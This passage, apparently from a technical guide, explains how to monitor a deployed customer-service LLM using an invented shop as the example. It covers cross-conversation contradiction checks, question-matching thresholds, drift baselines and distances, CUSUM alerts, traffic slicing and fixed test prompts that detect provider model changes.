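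The first step is to convert each question into an embedding and find its nearest neighbours. The shop's 20,000 daily questions make about 200 million pairs. Comparing the embeddings of every pair is feasible. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search over 20,000 records took 56 seconds. Testing every pair for contradictions is not feasible, because it would take 23 days even at a hundredth of a second per test. Keeping only the ten nearest neighbours of each question leaves at most 200,000 pairs, which would take about half an hour to test at the same speed.

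Next, the software extracts the details that should match across the answers. For return periods, these are the number of days, the event that starts the count and the items covered. "30 days from delivery" and "30 days from dispatch" contain the same number but can give a customer different deadlines.

If replies vary too much for simple rules to compare them, a language model is needed. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), which concerns a mental health chatbot, includes a prompt that extracts five to fifteen factual statements from a response, leaving out opinions. Another prompt checks those statements for contradictions, including conflicts of quantity and time. Both prompts examine one response at a time, but the shop could give the second prompt statements from replies to two different customers.

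The contradiction test should check whether both replies can be true, because replies can differ without conflicting. If one customer is told she has 30 days to return an item, and another is told he has 30 days and a free return label, both answers may be correct. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a guide to replacing the model in a production system, uses a judge prompt that checks only for contradictions. An existing measure had marked answers as wrong for including correct details that were missing from the reference answer.

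*Beyond Correctness* (2026) defines a contradiction strictly enough to serve as a checklist. The two claims must concern the same object, under the same conditions, at the same time and with the same measurement convention, and be impossible to reconcile. The definition is for claims within one response, where the conditions rarely change, but conditions often differ between customers.

The choice of judge also affects how many contradictions are found. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models contradictory statements about the positions of fictional places and measured how often they detected the contradiction. GPT-4o did so in 15% of cases and o4-mini, a reasoning model, in 99%. Both models are old and the task is artificial, but the gap is wide enough to justify testing any judge on known contradictions. Otherwise, a report with no conflicts might only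 mean that the judge missed them.

The last step is to report groups of answers instead of conflicting pairs. If 340 customers were told "30 days" and 60 were told "14 days", there are 20,400 conflicting pairs but possibly only one fault. A useful report lists the two answers, how many customers received each, and a few example traces for each.

### How similar two questions need to be

Most of the evidence on matching questions comes from semantic caching. A semantic cache saves money by returning a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. Its designers therefore have to work out when two questions call for the same answer, and a passive consistency check depends on the same judgement.

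The usual rule for matching questions is a cut-off on the similarity of their embeddings. Xin and Abouelseoud tested it on two benchmarks with about 210,000 requests in total. At a cut-off of 0.80, the cache returned a wrong answer to 11.4% of requests on one benchmark and 34.3% on the other. At 0.99, the figures were 2.7% and 1.4%, but the cache matched far fewer questions. These percentages count all requests, including those with no match, so the share of matches that were wrong is higher. However, a human check found errors in the benchmarks' labels that make the cache look worse than it is.

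In one of their examples, which could also come from the invented shop, questions about pausing a subscription and cancelling it score as highly similar but need different answers.

A cut-off that suits one system may not suit another. *TweakLLM* (2025) used a different embedding model on pairs of questions from Quora. Raising the cut-off from 0.70 to 0.97 increased the share of matches that were right from about 90% to 97%, but at the higher cut-off the software found only about a fifth of the true matches. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the scores of right and wrong matches overlap heavily, so no single cut-off separates them.

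Published rankings aren't enough to choose a matching model either. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (Baral, Ralev and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models that rescore candidate matches. The model that scored worst on the standard ranking measure did best, on average, at deciding whether to reuse an answer. The shop should therefore test the whole matching step on its own questions.

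Bad matches do less harm in a monitor than in a cache, because each one usually wastes a contradiction test rather than showing a customer a wrong answer. The shop can therefore set a fairly low cut-off and rely on the judge to reject bad matches, as long as the judge is given both questions along with both answers. With only the answers, it might report a conflict between the instructions for pausing a subscription and those for cancelling one.

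A model trained on labelled pairs from the application can work better than a general-purpose one. In Xin and Abouelseoud's tests, this training raised the AUROC for telling right matches from wrong ones from 0.72 to 0.88 on one benchmark and from 0.60 to 0.71 on the other. But on several years of customer-support messages to two brands on Twitter, the share of right matches drifted over time, and the trained model did worse than the same model without the training. The team running the application would therefore have to keep labelling new pairs.

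There is little evidence from deployed systems. The caching studies measure whether two questions match, not whether the answers customers received contradict each other. Published results for contradiction checks across different customers' conversations are hard to find, so there is no good estimate of how many reported conflicts would be real errors. Even for caches, Baral and colleagues, most of whom work at the database company Redis, describe monitoring a cut-off without labels as an open problem. The shop should treat its first few hundred reports as a trial and have people read all of them.

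### Answers that ought to differ

Suppose that in one day 400 customers of the example shop ask about returning shoes. The assistant tells 340 of them they have 30 days and the other 60 they have 14. The shop's actual policy allows 30 days for most shoes, but only 14 for outlet shoes and for anything ordered before 1 November. Sorting the replies by these conditions gives the following breakdown.

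| Shoes | "30 days" | "14 days" | Correct period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet shoes | 6 | 22 | 14 days |
| Other shoes ordered before 1 November | 9 | 18 | 14 days |
| All other shoes | 325 | 20 | 30 days |

If the monitor had ignored the conditions and treated the rarer answer as wrong, it would have flagged all 60 "14 days" replies, 40 of which were right, and missed the 15 wrong "30 days" replies. Within each row, the rarer answer is the wrong one, so comparing replies within each row would flag exactly the 35 wrong replies.

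The rarer answer is sometimes right. If an outdated help page appeared first in most searches, most customers would read the wrong period. The report should therefore show both answers, and a person should look up the policy, which takes a minute per group.

To sort replies like this, the monitor needs the relevant facts in the trace. The trace needs both the order date, which determines the period, and the date of the question, which determines whether a correction to a help page applies. It should also include the country of delivery, since the customer's language is a poor substitute. If members of a loyalty scheme get 60 days, the trace needs the account type but not the customer's identity. The order lookup often returns these facts, so the record of that tool call may already contain them. If the customer hasn't logged in, the monitor can use only what she wrote, and it should put replies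 with unknown conditions in a separate group.

Messages that depend on conversation history are harder to compare. "And for boots?" means nothing by itself, and its embedding may resemble that of a question about prices. Before comparing it, the software should use the earlier messages to rewrite it as a complete question. Xin and Abouelseoud cite work by Atalar and colleagues (2026) on reusing answers in conversations with several turns. The distance between embeddings had an AUROC of only 0.62 to 0.74 for judging whether an old answer was acceptable, while a model trained on judged examples reached 0.75 to 0.89.

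Some questions are almost identical but should normally receive different answers, such as "Where is order 1041?" and "Where is order 1042?" *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested shopping requests that shared a structure but differed in details such as the item's name, and every match made by an ordinary similarity cache was wrong. The shop should leave such questions out of the comparison and can instead check each answer against the result of the order lookup.

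Sorting customers too finely can also leave few replies to compare in each group. Ten countries, three types of account and the three rows above would make 90 groups, with four or five of the 400 customers in each.

Replies should be grouped only by facts that ought to change the answer, such as the order date. Suppose the 20 wrong replies in the last row all came from an outdated help page. If the monitor also grouped replies by help page, those 20 would form their own group and all agree, and the conflict would disappear from the report. The help page, prompt version and model version should be kept out of the grouping, but an engineer can use them afterwards to look for the cause.

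### Questions linked by logic

Identical answers can also contradict each other. If the assistant answers "yes" to both "Can I return worn shoes?" and "Do you refuse worn shoes?", one of the answers is wrong. To detect this, the monitor has to combine each question and its answer into a full statement before comparing them. Here the statements would be "The shop accepts worn shoes" and "The shop refuses worn shoes".

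Where the provider offers logprobs, the shop can also test such a pair numerically. The probability of "yes" for a statement and for its negation should add up to about 1, so the size of the inconsistency is

|P(yes to the statement) + P(yes to its negation) − 1|

With probabilities of 0.90 and 0.60, this is 0.50. The measure shows that at least one probability is badly off, but not which one.

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested several such links. They wrote 350 logic questions and four variations of each. One kind adds a double negation, and another uses the contrapositive, which turns "if it rains, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". A model counted as consistent on a question only if it answered all five versions correctly.

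GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent on only 60.3% of the sets. Putting the question in the passive voice hardly affected its answers, but it answered both the original and the contrapositive correctly in only 72.4% of cases. GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% of the sets and o4-mini on 96.9%.

The strict measure makes the gap look dramatic. A model that answered each version correctly 90% of the time, independently, would get all five right in only 59% of cases. The questions are also artificial, since few customers write double negations in capital letters. But ordinary wording can have a similar effect. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that models' accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation appeared as a prefix or as the word "not". In the shop, a model could therefore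 be right about "Are these shoes non-returnable?" and wrong about "Are these shoes not returnable?", or the reverse.

More reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini to 85.4% but left GPT-5.4 at 86.6%. GPT-5.4 improved on nested negations but got much worse on questions with words like "all" and "some". On those, it answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250, and was wrong every time. The monitor should count such non-answers separately from contradictions, because "I can't tell" doesn't contradict "yes", and a sudden increase in non-answers is a different fault.

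For the shop, the most useful logical links between questions probably involve simple arithmetic. A customer may write, "My boots came three weeks ago, is it too late to send them back?" A similarity search could miss the link to "What is the return period?" because the two questions share few words. But if the order lookup gives the delivery date and the assistant has told most customers in her group "30 days", the software can calculate that she has nine days left. If the assistant tells her it is too late, one of the two answers is wrong, and the monitor can report the conflict without using a language model to judge it.

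## Baselines and deviation alerts on live traffic

Checks on individual answers can catch some errors, but they would not show the invented shop that its wrong answers had doubled overnight. For that, the shop has to compare today's traffic with a baseline from earlier traffic. It can only compare things it can count, such as refusals. A large deviation from the baseline is a reason to start reading answers.

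### What to track when the right answer is unknown

| Metric | What a change can indicate | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | Lost instructions, truncated replies, a different model | Whether a shorter reply omits something the customer needed |
| Refusal share | A new safety filter, a failed document search | Whether the refusals were justified |
| Format validity (share of replies that other software can read) | A changed model or prompt | Whether the values in a valid reply are right |
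| Language of the reply | Corrupted output, replies in the wrong language | Errors written in the right language |
| Tool use | Skipped order lookups, repeated calls | Whether the assistant used the result correctly |
| Retrieval scores (similarity between the question and the documents found) | Missing help pages, a damaged index, new topics | Whether the pages are up to date |
| Average confidence | Unfamiliar questions, changed settings | Errors the model makes confidently |
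| Judge scores | A broad decline in quality | Whether the answers or the judge changed |
| Distribution of questions | New products, new kinds of customer | Whether the assistant answers the new questions well |

Most of these take little compute, so software can calculate them for every request. Judge scores need an extra model call per answer, so the shop might score only 1,000 answers a day. It would first test the judge against answers that people have labelled.

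Comparing two metrics can narrow down the cause of a deviation. If refusals rise while retrieval scores fall, the search is probably failing to find the right help pages. If refusals rise but retrieval scores stay the same, an engineer should check the model or the prompt first.

A fault can be obvious in the distribution but barely change the average. Suppose replies average 100 tokens, and a bug cuts 5% of them off after ten tokens. The average falls only to 95.5, which could pass for normal variation, but the share of replies shorter than 20 tokens jumps from almost zero to 5%. The shop should chart a few percentiles, or the shares of very short and very long replies, as well as the average.

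Simple measurements of style can also reveal a change of model. *You've Changed* compared the distributions of linguistic features in text from five OpenAI models and Llama 3 70B, and a statistical test on those features could tell models apart. On live traffic, though, the style of the replies also depends on what customers ask.

Average confidence still misses errors that a model makes confidently, so *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) abandoned token log-probabilities as a signal for monitoring small compressed models.

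### Choosing the baseline

A baseline can be fixed, such as the first four weeks after launch, or rolling, such as the most recent four weeks. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), on drift in large e-commerce operations, implements both. Its fixed version compares each new batch of data with one unchanging reference set and takes much less computation than its rolling version, which compares each window with the one just before it.

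A rolling baseline hides a slow decline. Suppose the assistant's average judge score, out of 100, falls by 0.1 points every week, and the baseline is the average of the previous four weeks. Those weeks' scores were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 points higher than this week's, so this week's score is 0.25 points below the baseline. The gap stays at 0.25 points every week, even though the score falls by 2.6 points in half a year.

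In general, if the score falls by r points a week and the baseline averages the previous W weeks, then

gap = r × (W + 1) / 2

With a rolling four-week baseline and an alert set for a one-point drop below it, the score would have to fall by 0.4 points a week, or more than ten points in half a year, to trigger the alert. With a fixed baseline, a decline of 0.1 points a week would trigger it after ten weeks.

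A rolling baseline also absorbs sudden drops. If the score drops by 2 points and stays there, the gap between the score and the baseline is 2 points in the first week, then 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, and zero in the fifth. The alert can therefore stop even if nobody has fixed the fault.

Fixed baselines have the opposite problem: they flag ordinary changes, such as new products, rewritten help pages and the Christmas season. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) reports this trade-off in simulated groups of AI agents, where fixed baselines flagged ordinary change and rolling ones let slow harmful change through. The shop can run both, using the rolling baseline to catch sudden changes and the fixed one to catch slow ones. It should replace the fixed baseline only after somebody has read answers from before and after the change and is satisfied with the new ones.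 Resetting it automatically every quarter would turn it into another rolling baseline.

The length of the comparison window also matters. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) warns that large windows may miss rapid changes, while small ones might not capture gradual ones. An hour's data would show a failed deployment sooner than a week's, but a decline of 0.1 points a week would be too small to distinguish from noise in the hourly data.

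Much day-to-day variation is predictable. If customers try on their deliveries at the weekend, the shop will get more questions about returns on Monday, and comparing Monday with Sunday will raise an alarm every week. Comparing Monday with the previous eight Mondays avoids this, but a standard deviation computed from only eight values is typically off by about a quarter. Public holidays have no matching weekday, so the shop might compare them with the same holiday a year earlier.

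The baseline should also come from the same slice of traffic. German questions about warranties should be compared with earlier ones, also in German, since replies in German may always have been longer than replies in other languages.

### Comparing two distributions

For a single number, such as the refusal share, the shop can subtract the baseline from today's value. To compare a whole distribution, such as the mix of topics, it needs a measure of distance. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of drift detection methods, divides the work into four stages: selecting the data to compare, summarising each set (for example, as a histogram), computing a distance between the summaries, and checking that distance against what chance would produce.

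The population stability index is a common distance for categories. If p_i is the baseline share of category i and q_i is the present share, then

PSI = Σ_i (q_i − p_i) ln(q_i / p_i)

Suppose questions about returns rise from 40% to 50% of the shop's traffic, while delivery falls from 35% to 30% and product advice from 25% to 20%. The three terms are 0.022, 0.008 and 0.011, so the index is 0.041. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 mean the traffic mix is stable and values above 0.25 mean it has changed a lot.

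That rule ignores sample size. With B categories and samples of n and m questions, chance alone produces an index of about (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m). For three categories and 20,000 questions in each sample, this is 0.0002, so the shift in the example is certainly real even though it counts as stable under the rule. For ten categories and 50 questions in each sample, chance produces about 0.36, which would count as a large change even if nothing had happened.

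The index is also infinite if a category is empty on one side, as it would be on the day customers first ask about a product recall. Jensen-Shannon distance avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average, m_i = (p_i + q_i) / 2:

JSD = √{ [½ Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / m_i) + ½ Σ_i q_i ln(q_i / m_i)] / ln 2 }

It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no category in common, and in the example it is 0.086.

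*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) uses this distance for a Microsoft office suite with hundreds of millions of users, because it reacts strongly when a category is common in one set and missing from the other. Conversations must stay in the production environment, so software labels each one along 21 dimensions, such as the user's intent, tone, topic and language, and exports only the labels. An LLM assigns 17 of the labels, and the other four come from simple measurements. To make the distances easier to interpret, the researchers shuffle one distribution's shares among its categories 50,000 times and average the resulting distances. On the resulting scale, 1 means a perfect match and 0 means a match no better than a random shuffle.

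They used this score to compare live traffic with a test set of Excel document creation tasks that people had assembled by hand over the product's lifetime. The match was only 0.284. A model judge gave the application 4.29 out of 5 for accuracy on the old test set but 3.71 on a synthetic set built to resemble the traffic, so a team relying on the old set would have overestimated the product.

Charts that each track one dimension can miss a change in how dimensions combine. Suppose half of the shop's questions are in German and half are about returns, with no connection between the two. If all the German questions are later about returns and none of the others are, both charts stay at 50%. Levit and colleagues also keep daily counts for pairs of dimensions, which would expose such a change.

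Categories have to exist before anybody can count them. For questions on a subject that no category covers, the shop can compare embeddings directly, using maximum mean discrepancy. If x and x′ are questions from the baseline, y and y′ are present questions, and k is a measure of similarity between two embeddings, then

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

A common choice for k is exp(−d² / 2s²), where d is the distance between the embeddings and s sets how quickly similarity falls off. If the average similarity is 0.62 within October's questions, 0.62 within November's and 0.58 between the months, MMD² is 0.08. To see whether chance could explain that, the software pools the questions, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates MMD², repeating this a few hundred times with a new split each time. Comparing 2,000 questions from each period takes about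 8 million similarity calculations per split, while two full days of traffic would take 800 million. The test detects that the questions have changed but doesn't identify how, so somebody still has to read examples from the part of the embedding space where questions have become more common.

### Small shifts that last

Suppose the daily refusal share averages 2.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, and the average then rises to 2.3%, a shift of 1.5 standard deviations. A common alert fires when a day's value is more than three standard deviations from the baseline average, which here means above 2.6% or below 1.4%. After the shift, each day has only a 6.7% chance of crossing the upper limit, so the alert takes about 15 days (1 / 0.067) to fire on average.

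That alert wastes information because it judges each day separately. Several slightly high days in a row are much stronger evidence than one. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds them up. As *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* sets out, the software first expresses each day's value as a number of standard deviations from the baseline, y_i = (x_i − μ) / σ. It then computes

C_i = max(0, C_{i−1} + y_i − k)

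and raises an alarm when C_i exceeds a limit h. The allowance k pulls the sum back towards zero on ordinary days, and the sum cannot go below zero, so a long good period doesn't build up credit against a later decline.

With an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 4, a shift of 1.5 standard deviations adds 1.0 to the sum on an average day. The chart therefore alarms after about five days. Here is one such sequence:

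| Day | Refusal share | Standard deviations above 2.0% | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2.42% | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.18% | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 2.36% | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 2.32% | 1.6 | 5.1 (alarm) |

No single day came near the limit of three standard deviations.

The CUSUM chart detects this shift sooner without raising many more false alarms. If it is set to detect only rises, it raises one about every 335 days, compared with about every 370 for the daily limit. Detecting falls as well would double the CUSUM's false alarms, but raising its limit to 5 reduces them to one every 465 days across both directions, fewer than with the daily limit, and delays detection of this shift by only about a day. The daily limit detects large shifts sooner. For a jump of three standard deviations, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an average detection time of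 2.0 days for the daily limit and 2.6 for the CUSUM with a limit of 5, so it makes sense to run both.

In the university course *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) recommends an allowance of half the shift one wants to detect. An allowance of 0.5 is therefore best for shifts of one standard deviation, and 0.75 would be best for the shift in the example. The first day after the sum was last at zero is an estimate of when the trouble began, and the shop can look up that day in its list of deployments and prompt edits.

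These figures hold only if each day's deviation is independent of the previous day's. In Bourazas's example, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring values cuts the average time between false alarms from 200 observations to 38. Support traffic can easily be correlated like this, since one delayed shipment can lead to a week of similar questions. The remedy is to predict each day's value from the weekday and the days before it, then chart the difference between the prediction and the actual value.

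### Dilution and slices

A fault that affects few requests barely changes the overall average. Anthropic's 2025 routing fault affected 0.8% of one model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. If each affected answer lost 30 points of quality out of 100 (an invented figure), the overall average would have fallen by 0.24 points at first and by 4.8 points in that hour.

The shop could notice such a fall only if it were large compared with the random error in its average score. Suppose individual judge scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The average of a day's 1,000 scores then has a random error of 20 / √1,000, or 0.63 points, so a fall of 0.24 points would be too small to detect that day, while a fall of 4.8 would be obvious.

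If the shop could chart the affected 0.8% separately, it would have only eight judged answers a day, with a random error of 7.1 points. But a 30-point loss is more than four times that error, so the fault would be clear on the first day.

The advantage of charting a slice separately grows as the affected share shrinks. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026), which uses a CUSUM chart to catch model providers whose accuracy has slipped, shows that the delay before an alarm grows with the inverse square of the drop, so halving the drop quadruples the delay. If a fault affects a share s of requests, the total falls by s times the loss, so detecting the fault in the total takes 1/s² times as many requests as detecting one that affects every request. In a chart of the affected slice, the drop keeps its full size, but collecting enough of those requests takes 1/s times as many requests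 overall. At a share of 0.8%, the factors are 15,625 for the total and 125 for the slice.

Each slice has fewer judged answers than the traffic as a whole, so a drop within it takes longer to detect. A five-point drop in the same slice would need about 144 judged answers to exceed three times the random error, and at eight a day that takes 18 days. The shop can shorten this by sampling small slices more heavily than large ones. This slice receives 160 requests a day, so judging every answer would supply enough in one day. Each additional chart can also raise false alarms, so the shop can't slice by everything it records.

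Slicing traffic helps only if the fault is concentrated in some of the slices. Anthropic's customers could not slice by server, and if misrouted requests were spread evenly over topics, every topic would show the same 0.24 points as the total. Useful slices for the shop probably include topic, language, prompt version, the model identifier returned with the response, and the number of turns in the conversation. The last three correspond to faults that have occurred in real applications.

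Levit and colleagues used slices to find and repair a fault in how Microsoft's Copilot handled Excel files. They examined 2,346 questions about Excel files whose answers users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In half of these data, thumbs-downs were more common than average when the answer depended on formulas, filters or sorting, charts, or cell styling. None of the four differences was statistically significant at the usual threshold. But the team investigated them and found that the software preparing the files for the model had been dropping details such as formulas and filter settings to save space. After the team restored these details, eight of 20 sampled bad answers became satisfactory. An alert that required statistical significance would have missed all four slices, so weak signals can be worth investigating when they point to something easy to inspect.

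### Different questions or different answers

In the first section's example, refusals rose from 2% of responses in October to 5% in November. The assistant may have begun refusing questions that it used to answer, or customers may have begun asking more questions that it has always refused. The first is output drift, a change in the answers to the same kind of question. The second is input drift, a change in the questions. To separate them, the shop breaks the total down by topic:

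| Topic | Share of questions, October | Refused, October | Share of questions, November | Refused, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical products | 10% | 11% | 20% | 17% |
| Everything else | 90% | 1% | 80% | 2% |
| Total | 100% | 2% | 100% | 5% |

If w_i is a topic's share of the questions, r_i is its refusal rate, and a prime marks the November values, then the total change is

Σ_i (w′_i − w_i) r_i + Σ_i w′_i (r′_i − r_i)

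The first sum, 0.10 × 11 − 0.10 × 1 = 1 point, is the effect of the new mix of questions at October's refusal rates. The second, 0.20 × 6 + 0.80 × 1 = 2 points, is the effect of the assistant refusing more often within each type of question. Without this breakdown, an engineer might have attributed the whole three-point rise to a seasonal promotion on medical products.

The two effects can also offset each other. If customers ask many more easy questions about parcel tracking in December, the average judge score may rise even though the answers on every topic have become worse.

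This calculation assumes that the questions within each topic have stayed similar over time. If customers used to ask about the price of a blood-pressure monitor and now ask how to interpret its readings, the refusal rate for medical products will rise even though the assistant hasn't changed. Narrower topics reduce the problem but make the samples smaller. The shop can also pair each new question with the most similar one from October and compare the two replies.

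The labels can also drift. When Levit and colleagues turned labels into questions and had the LLM label those questions again, it often labelled rarer emotions such as curiosity as "neutral". If the provider updates the labelling model, topics may seem to grow or shrink overnight. The shop should keep a few hundred old questions and relabel them after each update.

A confirmed change in the answers may have a cause other than the model. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists the retrieval system, tools, user feedback and refusal policy among the things that can also change after deployment. Sending the same test prompts at regular intervals rules out changes in customers' questions as the cause.

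### Is a deviation a useful warning?

Xie argues that teams should monitor whether a system's behaviour has changed, rather than whether a particular answer is good. They can do this without labels, as the AMD team did when it counted how often Claude Code read files before editing them. A behavioural metric can also reveal changes that do not show up in accuracy. Bajaj cites a study in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of its output fell by a factor of 6.5.

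The objection to these alerts is that a change is not necessarily a decline. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources, point out that detecting drift establishes neither its cause nor its consequence. When the shop corrects its page on delivery charges, customers may stop asking follow-up questions, and the shorter conversations may trigger an alert even though the service has improved. An assistant that has quoted the wrong charge since its first day triggers no alert, because the error is part of the baseline.

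Many changes also make no difference to users. In 5,293 rated interactions, Levit and colleagues found that only seven of their 21 dimensions, including sentiment, intent and topic, had a stable link with user satisfaction. Most of the others had practically none. Alerts on all 21 would therefore have led people to investigate many shifts that users didn't care about.

The objection rules out using a deviation to measure quality or to justify rolling back a release, but it is much weaker against using one to decide which conversations to read. If refusals in one slice have just doubled, most of the day's reading should probably come from that slice rather than from a random sample. Before each planned change, the shop can also write down which metrics the change should move and in which direction. If it corrects a help page and conversations about delivery get shorter as expected, nobody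 needs to investigate, but someone should if refusals about warranties also rise.

### How quickly such alerts work in practice

The delays calculated above come from statistical theory, and measurements from deployed systems are scarce. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report an offline or controlled evaluation, and nine report one in live production. For generative AI, most of the evidence is vendors' claims.

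A controlled experiment gives some reason for caution. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B track changing quantities, such as budgets and warehouse stock, over 100-turn conversations. Every turn had an exact right answer. With the full conversation in the prompt, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, although the questions did not become harder. The logical coherence of the replies and the agreement between repeated answers fell far less, and the repeated reasoning became more similar. Only GPT-4o-mini had complete data for the measures based on repetition.

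Şenol then applied five drift detectors, including CUSUM, with thresholds set on conversations in which nothing changed. To give early warning, a detector had to raise an alarm before the fall in accuracy was detectable, stay within the permitted rate of false alarms, and do both across models. No combination of metric and detector met these conditions. Part of the reason is that one conversation contains too little data. In these tests, 100 turns were enough to detect only very large drops. The shop has thousands of conversations a day, so it can average a metric over all replies at the same turn number and compare the tenth turn with the first. But more data won't help if the metric hardly changes when accuracy collapses.

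Wu's study of a personal-assistant system is still the best record of detection delays in real use. Failures in that system went undetected for up to 60 days. It relied on tests, health checks and a human reader, so the delays don't show how quickly a statistical alert would have caught the failures. Wu found that the delay depended on the kind of failure, not on how complicated the code was. The failures that lasted longest were between components, for example where the deployed configuration differed from the intended one.

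Some of the failures were in the monitoring itself. A text-processing tool stopped at an invalid character, which disabled a monitoring script for seven days. Another 67 checks had been running empty commands for months and passing every time. On a dashboard, a broken monitor can look the same as an application with no problems. The shop should therefore raise an alert when a metric stops arriving. It should also occasionally feed its monitor a day of data with the refusals doubled, to see whether anyone gets a message.

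## Fixed test prompts that reveal a changed model

A fixed test prompt is an input sent unchanged at regular intervals. Because it doesn't depend on what customers ask, any lasting change in the output must come from the model or from the software and hardware that serve it.

### What can change behind a model's name

The model name in a request determines where the provider sends the request, but not exactly which system answers it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the parts that providers update on their own schedules: the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), hidden system prompts, misuse classifiers, sampling settings, hardware and serving software. A provider can also compress the model by quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely, or route requests to different servers. In April 2025, OpenAI released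 an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then withdrew it within four days, all without changing the model's name.

OpenAI has offered a field called `system_fingerprint` that is supposed to identify the configuration behind each response. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt with identical settings 11,600 times to each of six model names between March and May 2026. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints. Even the most stable one, a dated snapshot that is supposed to stay unchanged, returned its most common fingerprint in 18.8% of responses.

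An alert on this field would therefore fire constantly. The result doesn't show that the model's behaviour changed that often, since OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the values mean. OpenAI has also deprecated the field and left it out of its newer interface.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence of changing behaviour. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, while GPT-3.5 improved at the same task. The study compared openly different versions, so it shows how much an update can change a model's behaviour but does not show that a fixed version drifted.

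### Why one saved answer is not enough

The simplest test, comparing today's answer with a saved one, is useless for long answers because output varies even at temperature zero, as the first section describes. In the 1,000-run experiment cited there, from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the model wrote about the physicist Richard Feynman, and the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and eight with "New York City". The most common full text appeared only 78 times, so a string comparison of two runs would raise a false alarm more than 90% of the time.

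Practical tests compare two samples instead, one from before and one from now. They compute a distance between the samples, then use a permutation test, the random re-splitting described in the previous section, to check whether chance could explain it. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a distance at least as large as the real one. If three of 1,000 random splits do, the p-value is 0.003, and the system has probably changed.

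### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, apply this idea to whole responses. The software samples several responses to each of about 25 prompts from both systems. It then measures the similarity of two responses to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token:

k(y, y′) = Σ_i 1[y_i = y′_i]

"Within 30 days" and "within 14 days", taken as three tokens each, match at two positions. The software uses this similarity to calculate maximum mean discrepancy, the distance used earlier to compare customers' questions, and then runs the permutation test. The measure is crude because one extra word at the start shifts every later position, but it needed fewer samples than the alternatives Gao and colleagues tried.

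In simulations with an average of ten responses per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected about three in four of the real changes, which were quantisation and watermarking (hiding a statistical mark in the text). The test could also use the model's continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs to detect further training on code. Training in one domain usually affects responses in others, so test prompts don't have to resemble the shop's questions.

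Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each being one model served by one provider. All of them offered Llama models, whose weights Meta has published, and 11 differed from those weights. One provider's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. A closed model has no published weights, so the shop would have to compare new responses with earlier ones. That comparison can reveal a change, but not whether the provider was serving the advertised model to begin with.

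### Logprob tracking

Whole responses are expensive to sample every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token in return, along with the logprobs of the most probable alternatives. The logprobs fluctuate from one request to the next, so the software averages them over N requests in each period. If a token is missing from a response, the software gives it the lowest logprob in that response. With ā_i as the average logprob of token i, and n as the number of different tokens seen, the test statistic is

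S = (1/n) Σ_i |ā_i(before) − ā_i(now)|

Suppose three tokens had average logprobs of −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30 last week and have −0.53, −1.15 and −2.60 today. S is then (0.02 + 0.05 + 0.30) / 3, or 0.12. A permutation test determines whether that is more than the usual fluctuation.

To compare methods, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by training them further, removing weights or adding random noise. AUROC here is the chance that comparing an altered model with the original gives a larger distance than comparing the original with itself.

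| Method | AUROC | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are for sending each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices, so collecting ten samples takes ten hours. The confidence intervals for the first two AUROCs overlap, so the lead in accuracy is uncertain, but the costs differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Logprob tracking could also detect much smaller changes, in some cases a single step of further training.

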